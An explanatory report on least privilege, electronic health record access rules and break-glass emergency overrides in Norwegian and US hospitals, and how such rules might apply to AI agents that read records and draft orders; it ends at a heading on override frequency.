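# Least privilege and emergency overrides for AI agents in hospitals

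## What do least privilege, emergency override and AI agent mean in a hospital?

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each person or program gets only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. Hospitals follow the rule loosely. They give doctors and nurses wide access to patient records, let them open much of the rest in an emergency, and rely on later checks to catch abuse. This arrangement developed for human staff. AI agents are systems built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps by operating other software, and they now read the same records. Some draft prescriptions for a doctor to sign, and in a few trials agents issue prescriptions themselves. Hospitals therefore have to decide how much of the clinicians' freedom to give these agents.

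### The record and the order

The electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital system that holds patients' notes, results, medications and orders. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a US government introduction, describes it as a digital version of the paper chart. It usually also contains diagnoses, past illnesses, treatment plans, allergies, images such as X-rays, and billing details. A single record can combine material from several hospitals, clinics, laboratories and pharmacies. This helps with treatment but makes privacy harder to protect, because someone who opens a record to check one allergy could, unless something stops them, also read about an HIV test or a stay in a psychiatric ward twenty years earlier.

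Clinicians also act through the EHR by placing orders, which are instructions to give a drug, run a test or start a treatment. AHRQ's *Computerized Provider Order Entry*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, also lists admissions and referrals. Electronic orders replaced paper slips, phone calls and faxes, and they go directly to the recipient, according to PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a patient-safety primer. A draft order, which hospital staff often call a pended order, stays in the system but has no effect until an authorised person signs it.

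### Four steps between a user and a record

Access control determines who can do what in such a system. It first identifies the user, for example by a password or card. Authorisation then determines what the user may do, which in hospitals depends mostly on their job role and whether they have a recorded link to the patient, such as an admission or referral. Next, the system enforces that decision by opening the record or refusing access. Finally, it records the event in an audit log, which shows who opened or changed what, when and from where. After-the-fact review means checking these entries later to decide whether the access was justified.

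Much of this vocabulary goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder. It describes enforcement as a wall around each protected item, with a door and a guard who must check every visit. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since. If a doctor moved to another hospital yesterday, the system should not let them in today based on a check from last week.

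The federal rules on electronic health data in eCFR's *Technical safeguards* require US hospitals to take all four steps: give every user a unique identifier, verify the identity of whoever seeks access, admit only "persons or software programs" with granted access rights, and record and examine activity. Hospitals also need a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency. Because the access rule covers software programs, it applies to AI agents as well as nurses. A log that nobody reads would seem to fall short, since hospitals have to examine activity as well as record it.

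### Least privilege and the safe default

The usual source for least privilege is the same 1975 paper, in which Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In one of their examples, an airline reservations clerk may make or cancel a booking for a passenger whose name the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for the flights that clerk handles. The airline might keep the list from the reservations clerk so that a police request for it goes to a manager at the right level.

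The main purpose of the rule is to limit damage, since an accident or error can reach only as far as the access of the person or program that causes it. The rule therefore applies even when nobody suspects the user of anything, as with the reservations clerk in this example. Narrow access also leaves investigators fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse.

Saltzer and Schroeder paired this with a principle for unforeseen cases, called fail-safe defaults, under which a system should deny access unless a rule grants it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a programmer makes a mistake in a rule that grants access, the system turns away a legitimate user, who complains, and the programmer fixes it, whereas a mistake in a rule that blocks access lets the wrong person in, perhaps without anyone noticing. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design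 Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in emergencies.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one may be risky, and its builders should check that they have dealt with the risk. Hospitals openly break the principle about defaults.

### Why hospitals permit when in doubt

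The case for refusing access by default depends on refusals doing little harm. This is mostly true for a bank. *Healthcare fail open vs fail closed* (2013), a blog post on health-data security, points out that when a bank's security system fails, the bank tells its customers to come back tomorrow. A doctor with an unconscious patient cannot wait until tomorrow. Saltzer and Schroeder expected an annoyed user to report a mistaken refusal, but here the doctor would discover it at the bedside, possibly after the patient had received the wrong drug.

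In the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad argues that clinicians need to be able to bypass access control in emergencies and other unexpected situations, because care is often unpredictable and hard to capture in strict rules. Røstad puts the availability of information before privacy in a crisis. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to health records, classes the electronic health record as a safety-critical system, along with railway signalling, nuclear plant controls, air traffic and banking. Hystad reports that the standard rule in most of these systems is "when in doubt, deny access", while in health care it is always "when in doubt, permit access".

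US privacy law takes a similar approach. Its "minimum necessary" standard, which resembles least privilege, requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to limit the use and disclosure of health information to what the purpose requires. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department, the standard does not apply when one provider discloses records to another for treatment or requests them for that purpose. It does apply to the use of records for treatment within a single hospital, according to HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery*, but the hospital has substantial discretion. It may give the staff who treat patients access to entire records if its policy explicitly states and justifies this.

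It is harder to establish how much harm refusals do in practice. Hystad cites a 2008 survey by Andresen and Aasland in which 26.5% of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers reported that they had been unable to carry out tasks because they lacked access. In another Norwegian survey, by Faxvaag and colleagues, 37% of hospital respondents said they put work off because of access control, and 25% said they had not looked at a patient's record before giving care. Slow logins may explain part of the second result. Both surveys rely on staff's own reports, and neither figure is a measure of patient injuries. Still, the surveys make it plausible that clinicians who cannot easily get access to a record will often carry on without the information.

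But wide access may also make care less safe, because patients who fear misuse may withhold facts that their treatment depends on. Hystad gives some reason to think this fear is common. In a survey that Norway's data protection authority presented in 2008, 17% of respondents had "no trust" that hospital employees refrain from looking at personal information without good reason.

*healthcare fail open vs fail closed* argues that health care systems should refuse access by default, as banks do, and allow it only on overwhelming evidence that refusal would do more damage than a breach of privacy. A natural disaster or a doctor's professional judgement about a particular patient could justify an exception, but the exception need not cover everything. In a disaster, staff might view records broadly and write simple prescriptions while the system still refuses orders for reconstructive surgery.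 The post adds that some patients would rather die than have their information exposed, and that a hospital might have to accept that choice if they are well informed.

The two positions are probably closer than the slogans suggest. Both would let a doctor open the record of an unconscious patient. They disagree about how far that example generalizes, since the post denies that every use of a record for treatment is so urgent that safety must outweigh privacy. Both also assume that the decision is made by a person who has a patient to care for, can judge the need, and will answer for the decision later.

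An emergency override lets a user open a restricted record at once by stating a reason. It is also called a break-glass override, after the pane that protects a fire alarm. The system logs the access, and someone may review it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary contains a similar, earlier idea, the "prescript", a rule that users must follow before they get access, which makes them judge whether they need it. An override can also open only part of a record. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes an override for emergencies in which the patient's explicit consent is unavailable, and it would limit disclosure to the minimum necessary.

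Overrides rely heavily on the review that comes afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of recording breaches instead of preventing them. They compared it to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get at the papers but will leave visible damage. A clever attacker on a computer can undo the traces, so the damage may not show. Review is also difficult in hospitals because the person using an override is normally a legitimate member of staff, so the log entry for an abusive access can look much like the entry for a proper one.

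### What an AI agent is, and what it may have the power to do

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work with computer systems on a human user's behalf by repeatedly calling tools. A tool is any software the model can operate. The agent uses each tool's output to choose its next step. If a user asks for a summary of recent emails about an event, for example, the agent would search the mailbox, open the messages, write the summary and save it to a file. In a hospital, the tools could be a record search, a viewer for laboratory results and an order form. The agent can also stop and pass the case or decision to a human, which is called escalation.

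Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent receives its task in everyday language, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that nobody can set the right limits until the task arrives. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on one numbered entry in a software project's list of issues. The agent needs only to open that entry and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the entry, the right limits change. In a hospital, a user might ask an agent to "list this patient's current medicines" or "see whether anyone on the ward needs a lower dose". Both are short requests about drugs, but the second requires access to the records of every patient on the ward.

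Access also differs in kind. Computer systems have long distinguished permission to read from permission to write. In hospitals it makes sense to split write permission into proposing and executing, because draft and active orders have such different effects. Permission to read lets an agent search and open records. Permission to propose lets it prepare a draft order for someone else to sign, and permission to execute lets it place an active order that goes straight to the pharmacy or the laboratory.

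An agent that can only read records can still expose private information, and the hospital can't undo the disclosure. An agent that can also propose orders may suggest a wrong dose to a busy doctor, who may not notice the error. If the agent can execute orders, it can order that dose before any doctor has reviewed it, and the patient then depends on whatever checks the pharmacist and nurse make.

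An agent need not acquire these powers in that order. A hospital could let an agent execute one kind of order, such as a repeat blood test, while letting it read only one line of the record. Using one power can also reveal what the agent learned through another. If an agent reads a restricted note and proposes a different drug because of it, the proposal may disclose what the note said.

### An unconscious patient at night

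In a hypothetical case, an ambulance brings an unconscious patient with a head wound to an emergency department at 3:10 a.m. No one who could answer questions has come with the patient. The patient's record shows a prescription for a blood thinner, a drug that prevents clots and makes bleeding harder to stop. It also contains psychiatric notes, which the hospital restricts to the team that wrote them. The doctor on duty needs to know quickly which blood thinner the patient takes and when the last dose was, because the antidote to one blood thinner may not work against another.

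The hospital runs an agent for medication reconciliation, which means comparing drug lists from different sources to work out what a patient actually takes. The agent starts while the doctor examines the patient. The family doctor's list and the pharmacy's list name different blood thinners. The EHR also shows that the restricted notes contain a medication entry, but not which drug it is. The drug could be a sleeping pill that the patient stopped taking years ago, or it could be an antidepressant, and some antidepressants raise the risk of bleeding in people on blood thinners.

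The hospital has set these limits:

| | Doctor on duty | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, allergies and test results | May read | May read, for this patient only |
| Restricted psychiatric notes | May open with a break-glass override, stating a reason | No access and no override |
| Draft order | May prepare | May prepare, for the doctor to sign |
| Active order | May sign and send | May not place |

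The doctor can break the glass, but may not think to unless the agent mentions the hidden entry. Should the agent mention it, when even that reveals that the patient has a psychiatric history? If the doctor is too busy keeping the patient alive to respond, should the agent wait, fetch someone else, or open the notes itself because the doctor would have been allowed to? If the doctor does open the notes, it is unclear whether the agent may read them too, and for how long.

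Orders raise different problems. Suppose the agent relies on the wrong list and drafts an order for the wrong antidote, and the doctor glances at it and signs. Who made the mistake? When a reviewer reads the log weeks later, whose name should be on the night's accesses, and what would the log have to contain for the reviewer to tell which were justified?

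## How do hospitals decide who may open a patient's record?

The emergency doctor could read the unconscious patient's list of medicines without asking anyone, because the hospital had decided in advance that emergency doctors may do so. The simplest access rules depend only on a person's job. More precise rules also depend on the ward and the time of day, or require a recorded link between the clinician and the patient. These rules keep out more people who have no reason to open the record, but they require staff to keep more information up to date.

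### Access by job role

Under role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as ward nurse or pharmacist, and then assigns people to that role. Hystad traces the idea to a 1992 paper by Ferraiolo and Kuhn and reports that most electronic health records use some form of it. It saves a lot of work because, when a nurse resigns, the administrator removes the nurse from one role instead of revoking hundreds of separate permissions.

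Roles work well for separating staff by occupation, because a job title alone can be enough reason to refuse access. Helse Bergen, a hospital trust in western Norway, tells patients that its cleaners, kitchen staff and technicians have no access to any record system. Some administrative staff do have access, because they check that the hospital has registered treatment correctly.

A job title does not show which patients a nurse is looking after. If every nurse can open every record, a nurse on the maternity ward can read about a neighbour on the surgical ward. Hospitals therefore tend to base access on both role and workplace. Normen's *Access control* (2015), a fact sheet from the Norwegian health sector's code of conduct for information security, gives "Nurse in ward A7" as an example. But this also blocks some staff who need access. When the orthopaedic ward calls in a heart specialist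 whose role covers only the heart department, the specialist cannot open the patient's record.

An organisation chart may also not match where staff work. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report on four hospital trusts by Norway's auditor general (Riksrevisjonen), describes midwives in the north of the country who could open records at several hospitals. The hospitals were far apart, but on paper all their midwives belonged to the same department.

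### Access by ward, shift and location

Under attribute-based access control, the system grants or denies each request based on facts about the user, the patient and the circumstances. A rule might let a nurse open a record only if the nurse is on shift, the patient is on the same ward, and the computer is inside the hospital. The nurse could then open a patient's record at work one evening, but not from home the next day when off duty.

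It would do less well with a float nurse, who works on whichever ward is short of staff. Suppose a manager phones the nurse at six in the evening to cover for a sick colleague, and nobody updates the roster. The system will refuse the nurse access to the new patients' records and may still allow access to those of the old patients. This kind of gap seems to be common. When Hystad asked access administrators in Norwegian hospitals about their main difficulties, they ranked the lack of a connection between the record system and the personnel system second.

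Moving a patient at night can cause the same failure. If a porter takes a patient to a new ward at 2 a.m. and the secretary who registers transfers arrives at eight, the administrative system still lists the old ward until then, and staff on the new ward can't open the record. Røstad, whose thesis also covers how staff at eight Norwegian hospitals got around access limits, recommended adding this situation to the accepted reasons for opening a record manually.

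A hospital can make up for such gaps by widening access when they are most likely. Riksrevisjonen describes how doctors on call at the University Hospital of North Norway received an additional duty role that opened records across departments. This helps the doctor at night, but it gives up some of the precision that the hospital wanted from the extra facts.

### Access through a treatment relationship

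A third method requires a recorded link between the clinician and the patient, such as a referral, an admission or an appointment. Under this method, the heart specialist can open the record once the orthopaedic team has recorded its referral, whichever department the specialist belongs to.

The method works less well once the link has ended, because staff may still have legitimate reasons to open the record. A test result may arrive after the patient has gone home, for example, when the system no longer has a link on which to base access. Clinical users in Hystad's survey complained that they too often had to give themselves access in order to check test results, send a printout to a family doctor or deal with a patient whose treatment had finished.

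### Norway: access follows from a decision to treat

Norway has built its national rules around this third method. Direktoratet for e-helse's *EPJ standard* (2019), the national standard for access to health records, explains why hospitals are poorly suited to two methods common elsewhere, in which a manager authorises either named people for each sensitive document or a whole department at once. Hospital staff deal with large numbers of patients and meet unforeseen situations every day. According to the standard, the risk of wrong treatment would be unacceptable if they had to wait for authorisation each time. But standing access to everything they might one day need would let many of them permanently read most of every patient's record.

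The standard instead bases access on decisions that clinicians already make. When a doctor records a decision to admit a patient or order a test, the people who will carry it out get access to the information they need. A person's role determines which decisions they may make or help carry out, but it does not by itself give access to any record. Normen adds that access must end when the need ends, for example when the treatment is over.

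Hystad retells an example from an earlier version of the standard. A surgeon operates on a patient, decides on a check-up a year later, and records which information the check-up will require. When the patient returns, a different doctor opens the record by selecting the check-up. The system records that this doctor had access in order to carry out the surgeon's decision. If the patient has demanded that staff get consent before reading part of the record, the doctor must get it before opening that part.

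In practice, most Norwegian hospitals apply the standard through one product, DIPS. Elde (2024), in *Norwegian profiling work on AuditEvent*, puts its share of specialist health care at about 85%, which is the company's own figure. DIPS has three kinds of access, and two of them take their nicknames from the lights on a road. Hystad and Riksrevisjonen describe them in much the same way:

| | Ordinary access | Self-activated access ("green light") | Emergency access ("blue light") |
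|---|---|---|---|
| When staff use it | The system finds a link, such as an admission or a planned appointment | The system finds no link, but the user has a legitimate reason | The patient needs urgent help and the other two are not enough |
| What the user has to do | Nothing extra | Choose a reason from a list, with an optional comment | Write a reason |
| What it opens | The parts of the record that the user's role allows | The same parts, for patients who are on another ward, not yet admitted or already discharged | Usually all medical information, though a hospital may hold back some psychiatric documents |

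DIPS grants ordinary access based on sixteen standard links, which include being the patient's main contact, a referral that awaits assessment, and the patient's name on the operating list. For an admitted patient, the software first looks for an admission to a particular unit. It then checks whether the user has access to that unit and shows the document types that the user's role permits. According to Hystad, staff count as involved in the treatment because it takes place in the unit where they work.

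Ordinary access in DIPS is looser than the phrase "decision to treat" suggests. On a ward with thirty beds, a nurse with six patients can presumably open all thirty patients' records. This is closer to ward-based control than to a separate decision about each nurse and patient, although there is an added check that the patient has a reason to be on the ward.

Self-activated access covers legitimate work that the ordinary rules miss. DIPS comes with fifteen standard reasons for using it, including a call from the patient or a relative, an external test result, research and teaching. If nobody had recorded a referral, the heart specialist would choose another standard reason, a consultation on another ward. Each hospital decides which roles may use which reasons. The access lasts one day unless the user sets a longer period.

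Emergency access is meant to be rare. Under Normen, hospitals are to document the justification for each use and follow it up as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from normal procedure. Staff may even use emergency access to open information that the patient has asked the hospital to withhold, if the patient's life and health justify it. At Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway, staff gave themselves access about 33,600 times in two months of 2013, using emergency access for only 180 of those.

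Sørlandet introduced the decision-based rules in 2012, and Hystad's thesis is one of the few studies of how they worked for the staff. It used a Delphi survey, in which a panel answers in several rounds and then ranks the answers. The clinical users' top complaint was that the automatic links did not cover enough of their work. Their second was that the green-light list had too few reasons that matched why they were actually opening the record. The order deserves little weight, because the users' agreement on it scored only 0.15 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

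None of the ten complaints on the users' final list was about being unable to open a record. Hystad suggests that this is because they could all give themselves access. If so, self-activated access had replaced refusals with delays, which are irritating but much safer. Self-activation also put pressure on the hospital to relax the rules. In its final report on the project, Sørlandet acknowledged that it had granted wider access than it first wanted, partly because DIPS could not be fitted to every treatment process and partly because staff found constant self-activation cumbersome. The auditor general also concluded that staff at the four trusts it examined had more access than their work required.

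### Restricted notes, colleagues and well-known patients

Some information needs more protection than the ordinary rules give it. Patients in Norway have a right to demand that a hospital block all or part of their record. Hystad explains that a block in DIPS can cover the whole record, a section or a single document, and can apply to one user or many, permanently or for a set period. For example, a nurse who becomes a patient at the hospital where she works can keep her closest colleagues out of her record while the team that treats her reads it as usual.

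Blocks and restricted categories cause trouble when they hide information the next clinician needs. The highest-ranked suggestion from clinical users in Hystad's survey was that when a psychiatric department refers a patient to a department for physical illness, the receiving staff should have access to the referral. At the time, a department could apparently receive a patient without being able to read the letter that explained why.

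Norwegian hospitals have disagreed about how strictly to separate psychiatric records from physical health records. According to Riksrevisjonen, the University Hospital of North Norway kept the two apart, and staff could get from one to the other only through emergency access. In Bergen the two services shared a record, and doctors in either could open the other's notes by self-activation. Norway's health minister told the auditor that many staff need both kinds of information, citing patients with complex conditions, changes in the course of treatment, and greater specialisation and collaboration. To read the psychiatric notes of the unconscious patient with the head wound, a doctor would have to declare an emergency under the northern rule, but in Bergen could have chosen a reason from a list.

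Well-known patients raise a different problem, since many people are curious about them and few have a medical reason to look. A hospital could restrict a politician's record to a list of named staff, which would probably work for a planned hip operation. But if the politician had a heart attack at night and went to intensive care, nobody on the team there would be on the list, and they would have to break the glass to open the record. Norwegian hospitals have tended to rely on checking afterwards who looked.

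### What has changed in Norway since 2014

Under the 2019 standard, a role alone still did not give anyone access to a record. But Direktoratet for e-helse announced in the same document that it would stop maintaining the standard, even if the law changed. The larger change is that clinicians can now open records held by other organisations, which Parliament voted to allow in June 2014. This makes it harder to establish who is treating whom, because the hospital that holds the record may know nothing about the clinician who wants it.

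HL7 Norway's *NO Domain Trust Framework ("Nasjonalt tillitsrammeverk") AuditEvent Implementation Guide*, a draft guide to logging such access, gives an example. An anaesthetist who formally belongs to one Oslo hospital is preparing a patient for eye surgery at another. The patient reports allergic reactions to earlier anaesthesia, so the anaesthetist needs previous providers' notes to find out which drugs they used. The planned operation justifies opening those notes, whereas the anaesthetist's job title and home department would not.

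The request therefore has to include its own justification. Norsk helsenett's *PJD* (2026), a technical specification from the state company that runs the health service's network, requires each request to name the clinician, the organisation, the patient, the health service involved and the purpose, which can be treatment, emergency treatment, coordination of care or breaking the glass. A further field can show why the clinician has no consent, for instance because the patient is unconscious. The request can also identify the decision that opened the record in the clinician's own system and show whether the clinician selected that decision manually. Knowing whether it was selected manually would let the other hospital tell ordinary access from self-activated access, but this detail is optional. A hospital may thus learn that the purpose was "treatment" without learning which decision opened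 the record.

Hospitals and other providers in Central Norway use a shared record, Helseplattformen. The first principle in *Prinsipper for tilgang til journalinnhold i Helseplattformen* is that staff should have the necessary and relevant information when they need it, regardless of which organisation recorded it. Access therefore depends less on organisational boundaries and more on the judgement of what is necessary.

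Hurlen and Skifjeld (2025), in *Access Is a Clinical Decision*, would give the patient a larger part in that judgement. They argue that shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient choose a treatment together, should apply equally to sharing information. Their paper is a two-page proposal and does not change the national rules. In the 2019 standard the clinician's decision opens the record and the patient may object, whereas Hurlen and Skifjeld would have the two decide on access together. An unconscious patient cannot take part in that decision, so any such system would still need a rule for emergencies.

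### The American rule, and whether it covers an agent

US law bases access on the "minimum necessary" rule rather than on a decision to treat. The rule is in section 164.502(b) of the regulations under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law. A hospital must identify which staff or groups of staff need information, which categories they need and under what conditions. In practice this leads to role-based access. For example, a billing clerk may need dates and procedure codes but not a psychiatrist's notes.

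The exception for treatment covers disclosures to a health care provider and requests by one. If a specialist asks another hospital for a patient's history, that hospital does not have to work out which pages the specialist needs. The exception does not cover uses within a single hospital.

It is unsettled whether the exception covers an AI agent that works for a clinician. Neither the rule nor the health department's guidance on it mentions such agents, so the answer has to come from wording written for people and organisations. When a hospital runs an agent on its own systems to read its own records, the reading appears to count as a use, so the exception would not apply and the hospital would have to decide how much information the agent's work requires. The guidance allows policies that open entire records to doctors, nurses and "others involved in treatment", but it is unclear whether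 "others" can include software.

The case for the exception is stronger when the agent requests records from another hospital. The agent acts for a doctor or hospital, which is a health care provider, so the request is arguably the provider's own. But a software company often runs the agent, and the regulations would normally class that company as a business associate, a contractor that handles health information for a hospital. The minimum necessary rule binds business associates too, and on a literal reading, sending records to a contractor is not a disclosure to a health care provider. The company could reply that it only carries the information to the doctor who asked for it. That reply seems more convincing if the agent fetches one test result than if it copies the entire record and works out later what it needs.

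Even if the exception applies, it only removes a limit, so a hospital may still set tighter rules for software than for doctors. A more basic problem is that the Norwegian standard defines whoever gets access to carry out a decision as a person. An agent would presumably have to work under a clinician's access, or the rules would have to be changed to allow agents.

### Why precise rules are hard to write

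Most of the failures above happen because access rules rely on predicting who will treat the patient, where, and with what information, and in hospital care those predictions often turn out wrong. Hystad, drawing on Røstad, describes a typical patient whose diagnosis changes several times before anybody finds the real problem. Each change brings new tests and treatments, and the patient moves back and forth between people who ask for the same history again. Access systems are built around fairly fixed things, such as users, patients and departments, but care is a process that runs across them.

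Røstad proposed tying access more closely to predefined courses of treatment, so that staff could open a patient's record during the stages they were involved in. This might work very well for a planned hip replacement, but it would help less with a patient who arrives unconscious, since nobody yet knows which course of treatment applies.

There is also little evidence about which rules suit real clinical work. Hystad found many papers that propose models of access control but few that test them against what clinicians do. Earlier research cited in Hystad's thesis found that clinicians had usually taken no part in designing the models. When Hystad asked clinicians what they wanted, their requests conflicted. They asked to choose which parts of a record to open when they gave themselves access, which would make access more precise. They also asked for a single standard reason they could use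 every time they opened a record. This would save some clicks, but the log would no longer show why anyone had opened a record.

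## How does a break-glass override work, and how often is it used?

The doctor treating the unconscious patient has no ordinary right to read the restricted psychiatric notes, but may open them with a break-glass override. The rules leave most details of the override to hospitals, which set it up in different ways. Drug alerts and medicine cabinets also have overrides, but overriding a record restriction only lets the user see more information. The logs that researchers have studied suggest that staff use break-glass overrides mostly for routine work.

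### One override, step by step

Suppose the doctor clicks on the hidden medication entry at 3:14 a.m. The system finds no rule that gives the doctor access, so it blocks the request and shows a warning. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues) describes such a warning at São João, a large hospital in Porto. The warning protected genetic test reports, which Portuguese law reserves for a defined group of specialists, and told users about the override procedure, the law behind it and the possible consequences. *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) proposes that the warning also explain which permission the user lacks and why, since even experienced users often can't tell which actions they could justify.

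The doctor can still back out. If the doctor continues, many systems ask for the password again. This stops a passer-by from using a computer the doctor left unlocked, but it does little about shared passwords. At two of the four Norwegian hospital trusts that Riksrevisjonen examined, staff had borrowed each other's user names and passwords, which would make the log show the wrong person.

Next, the doctor gives a reason. Some systems provide a list of reasons, others have a free-text field, and São João used both. "Urgent" would probably be enough to get access. A more specific reason, such as "Unconscious, on a blood thinner, need to identify second drug", takes longer to type, but a reviewer could check it against the rest of the record.

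The system then opens the notes, usually with limits. According to Hystad, who draws on Røstad, access commonly expires after a set time and covers only part of the record, so the user has to repeat the override to see another part. The doctor might see the medication entry without the therapy notes, if the hospital has divided the record that finely. Each repeat takes time that an emergency doctor may not have.

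The last step is a log entry and, in some hospitals, an alert. The Norwegian system DIPS keeps overrides in separate logs, so reviewers do not have to search for them among millions of ordinary lookups. Ferreira and colleagues mention alerts by email, text message or phone call to a responsible person, who can then check whether the access was justified. The alert does not stop the access, and at 3:15 a.m. that person is presumably asleep, but it may mean that someone asks about the access the next morning rather than a year later.

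### Which steps the rules require

HL7, an international organisation that sets standards for health software, publishes a model of what an EHR system should be able to do. The model's break-glass function, *TI.2.1.2.8 Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger* (2025), covers only logging. The system must record every successful override, with the date and time, the organisation, the system, the network address, the event that triggered the entry, the reason for access and, if known, the user.

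US law is less specific. The HIPAA rule on emergency procedures (section 164.312(a)(2)(ii)) does not mention break-glass. A hospital that gives its emergency doctors wide routine access might hardly need an override to comply. The neighbouring rules on identity checks and logs apply to overrides only because they apply to all use of the system.

| Step | HL7's break-glass function | HIPAA's technical safeguards |
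|---|---|---|
| Warning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Second identity check | Not mentioned | Hospitals must verify identity, but not specifically at this point |
| Stated reason | The system must log it | Not mentioned |
| Time limit | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Log entry | Required for every successful override | Hospitals must record activity in general |
| Alert and review | Not mentioned | Hospitals must examine activity, with no specific duty to send alerts |

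The HL7 function covers only successful overrides, so a system could meet it without recording the users who read the warning and did not proceed. The Porto study shows that this group can be large.

Hospitals also choose which records to protect with break-glass. Some American hospitals include the records of all their employees and employees' close relatives, because colleagues may be tempted to look. *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA), explains that HIPAA does not specifically require this. The AMA recommends the extra barrier only for employees who ask for it, since a blanket rule slows clinicians down whenever they treat a colleague. It considers break-glass useful when staff from outside the hospital, for example in another emergency department, want to open sensitive records. The AMA represents doctors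 and has an obvious interest in reducing the steps they must take to open a record. Still, a barrier in front of thousands of records that few people would misuse is likely to produce many overrides that don't help a reviewer detect misuse.

Norwegian hospitals can decide whether to have emergency access. Hystad reports that Oslo University Hospital planned to introduce DIPS in 2014 without it.

### Emergency accounts

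The term "break-glass" also refers to an account with wide powers that administrators create in advance and lock away. Brucker and Petritsch describe the usual setup, in which the hospital puts the login details on a printed page, a magnetic-stripe card or a smart card, and may keep them in an actual glass cabinet. Someone monitors the accounts for use, and administrators clean up after each emergency, which would normally include changing the password.

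An emergency account, with login details kept on a card in a cabinet, is useful when the ordinary login system fails, because staff who cannot log in cannot reach the override button either. The account may open every record in the system, whereas an override lets a doctor open one patient's notes under the doctor's own login. The log may also show only the name of the emergency account, so the hospital would need a separate record of who took the card to find out who used it.

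Brucker and Petritsch want to replace these accounts with overrides built into the access rules, because the accounts take work to maintain and their login details can be lost or stolen. But in their design, the system must refuse an override unless it can meet every attached condition, which may include writing a log entry. If logging were required and the log server broke down, the doctor would be locked out of the psychiatric notes. A hospital that adopted the design would probably still want emergency accounts as a backup.

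### Permit first, check later

Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues point out that overrides of either kind are a serious security weakness because malicious users can exploit them. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to manage this risk. All of them move part of the control from the moment of access to a later check, so they depend on whoever does the checking.

*Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) begins by arguing that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. In Povey's example, an employee comes in early to print a proposal before a deadline, but someone has changed the printer's settings and the administrator can't be found. Normally nobody would want this employee to edit the settings file, but in this situation it is the sensible thing to do.

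Povey divides actions into three kinds: legitimate ones that the rules allow, dangerous ones that the rules forbid, and questionable ones that may be fine but need more access than the user normally has. An "optimistic" system also permits the questionable actions, but logs each one in enough detail for an administrator to reverse it later. Povey says this may suit health care, because the work is collaborative and urgent, but that the risk of fraud is too high in accounting.

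Povey states three assumptions behind the approach: users mostly behave well, they seldom need questionable actions, and an administrator can repair the damage. The last assumption fits medical records poorly. Povey's prototype could restore altered files on a Unix computer, and a hospital could likewise restore an altered medication list, but if a nurse reads a neighbour's diagnosis, the hospital can't undo that. The administrator can then only use Povey's other remedies, which are to explain the mistake, punish the user or withdraw the privilege.

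Brucker and Petritsch give overrides a formal definition. They treat an access policy as the set of action sequences it allows. If *P* is the hospital's regular policy, an emergency policy *E* must allow everything in *P* and something more:

*P* ⊂ *E*

An override is then an access that *P* denies and at least one active emergency policy allows. A hospital can have several emergency policies, some broader than others, and a separate rule governs who may activate them. In one of their examples, a low emergency level lets every user read any medical record. If more than one active policy allows the access, the system uses the one closest to *P* and applies its conditions, such as detailed logging or a confirmation from the user. During a major disaster, a hospital could activate a policy that skips the confirmation.

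The definition guarantees that nobody loses an ordinary right when the hospital raises the emergency level. It also lets the hospital choose which permissions an override can grant, whereas an emergency account tends to open everything at once. Brucker and Petritsch assume only that someone will evaluate and approve the overrides afterwards. They require a suitable log format but do not work out how many entries that person could handle. They advise hospitals to write the regular policy so that staff rarely need an override.

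*Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, by Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle, describes a system that moves almost all of the control to a check after the access. When a user asks for a record, the system verifies little more than the user's identity and basic authorisation. The user may later have to prove to an auditor that the access followed the rules. Suppose an auditor finds in the database log that Dr. David read Alice's record. David responds with two items from his own log: the hospital's rule that doctors may read their patients' records, and the entry that made Alice his patient. A program then checks whether together they justify the access. If David had relied on a colleague's permission, the auditor would then ask the colleague to prove that they had the right to give it.

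This scheme leaves most of the work to the user, who has to keep the evidence, and to software, which checks it. The auditor still has to decide whom to ask, and Dekker and colleagues deliberately leave that open. They imagine several independent auditors, including a government authority and a representative of a patients' union. The scheme also needs rules that a program can apply. "David was Alice's doctor" is easy to write in formal logic, but it would be much harder to write the kind of reason that overrides exist for, such as "the patient might have been bleeding into the brain and there was no time to ask".

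All three proposals largely assume that reviews are carried out properly. However, Riksrevisjonen found no systematic control or follow-up of staff's access to records at the four Norwegian trusts, even though the trusts had written procedures for checking logs.

### How often staff use overrides

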